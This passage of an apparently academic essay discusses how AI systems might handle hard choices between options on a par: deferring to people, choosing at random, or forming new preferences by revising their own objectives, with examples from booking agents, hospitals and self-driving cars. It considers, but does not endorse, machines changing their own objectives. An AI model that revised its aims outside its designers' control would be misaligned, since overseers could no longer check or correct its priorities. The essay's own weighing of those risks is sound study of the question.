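Suppose one of these designs works and a system can correctly mark a choice as hard. It then has three options: hand the choice to a person, pick at random, or form a preference of its own.

According to Wang, Chang favours having a machine halt and wait for human input when it reaches a hard choice. This keeps decisions about conflicting values with people, who can answer for them. Deferring doesn't guarantee a better choice, because a person may be no more able than the machine to rank the options. But the person can think about what matters to them and make a commitment, and so settle something about their own life that nobody else has the standing to settle.

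In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, a system that is certain of what a person wants never asks them if asking carries any penalty, even when the person makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also expect a system that has to estimate several utility functions to be more uncertain than one that estimates a single function, and so to defer more often. This could tire users, for example if a booking agent asked about every hotel.

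Picking at random takes less time and effort, and it may be fairer when the options benefit different people. Whether it is appropriate depends on the choice: Wang thinks a coin toss is entirely suitable for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but not for Sartre's student. Chang disagrees even about the holiday, because she thinks arbitrary selection between options on a par is always objectionable in some way. That seems too demanding for a weekend away, since a traveller who tosses a coin and then enjoys Lisbon hasn't neglected anything she should have done.

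A coin toss may be wrong when the stakes are high, even if neither option is better. If a hospital's system tossed a coin between two treatments, the patient could reasonably complain that nobody had asked her. Her complaint would be about who made the choice, which suggests that high stakes are often a reason for the machine to defer to the person affected rather than deliberate.

The remaining possibility is for the system to make up its own mind, which for Wang means deliberating until it forms a new preference, as people often do. If Sartre's student deliberated and decided to fight, he would become a person who puts the war first. If he went to war because of a coin toss, his priorities would not change. Wang argues that no known technology lets a machine change its objectives through deliberation, and calls this the *Resolution Problem*. Some programs can already modify their own reward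 models to a limited extent, but they do so under higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes.

Part of this is easy to imitate. A system with several reward models could discard the ones that favour gentleness and would then prefer the frank answer. Wang would reply that dropping models produces a preference without deliberation, but it is hard to say what more a machine would have to do. People's priorities also come from upbringing and circumstances they didn't choose. Wang accepts this but thinks that people, unlike machines, don't usually revise their aims for somebody else's purposes. That difference doesn't show that a machine couldn't do the revising.

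The more important question is whether anybody should want such a machine, and Wang offers considerations on both sides without reaching a verdict. A machine that resolved hard choices might seem more trustworthy, and if machines can be accountable at all, it could be accountable for its choice in a way that it couldn't be for a coin toss. But a system that can change its objectives may change them for the worse. It would need only limited freedom to settle a hard choice, but the line between limited and dangerous freedom may be difficult to draw. Its decisions would also be harder to explain because its objectives could change. People may also want to make some choices between values themselves, even if a machine could make them competently.

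### Choices too fast for a person

The case for letting machines form their own preferences is strongest where a person can't decide in time and a random choice would be inappropriate. Wang mentions driving, trading, healthcare and military uses. A self-driving car selects a path at every time step. If it chose ten times a second and one choice in a hundred was hard, it would have to consult its driver six times a minute, and the driver would have a tenth of a second to answer each time. That would defeat the purpose of the car and endanger everyone near it.

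Picking at random would be little better if the car picked again each time. A car that can't rank passing an obstacle on the left against passing it on the right may reasonably do either, but it mustn't switch between them ten times a second. It has to stick with its choice until it has passed the obstacle or the situation changes enough to make one side clearly better.

People can often make the hard choice beforehand. In the liver study, the computer can rank patients as soon as an organ arrives because policymakers have already had time to compare the rules and choose one. Regulators and cyclists could similarly agree in advance how much room a car should leave when it overtakes. The car would then apply a fixed trade-off, and in that respect it would have a single scale again. But the people who chose the trade-off would know that they had picked it from a range of reasonable ones, and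 they could change it themselves.

Rules written in advance can't cover situations that nobody foresaw. Wang is right that in those situations, neither waiting for a person nor tossing a coin may be acceptable. But that is also when people have the least chance to check a machine's new priorities before it acts on them. A cautious fallback, such as slowing down until the choice becomes easier or a person can take over, seems better if one is available. Sometimes none is, as when a car can no longer avoid a collision, but then a tenth of a second leaves little time for the deliberation Wang has in mind.
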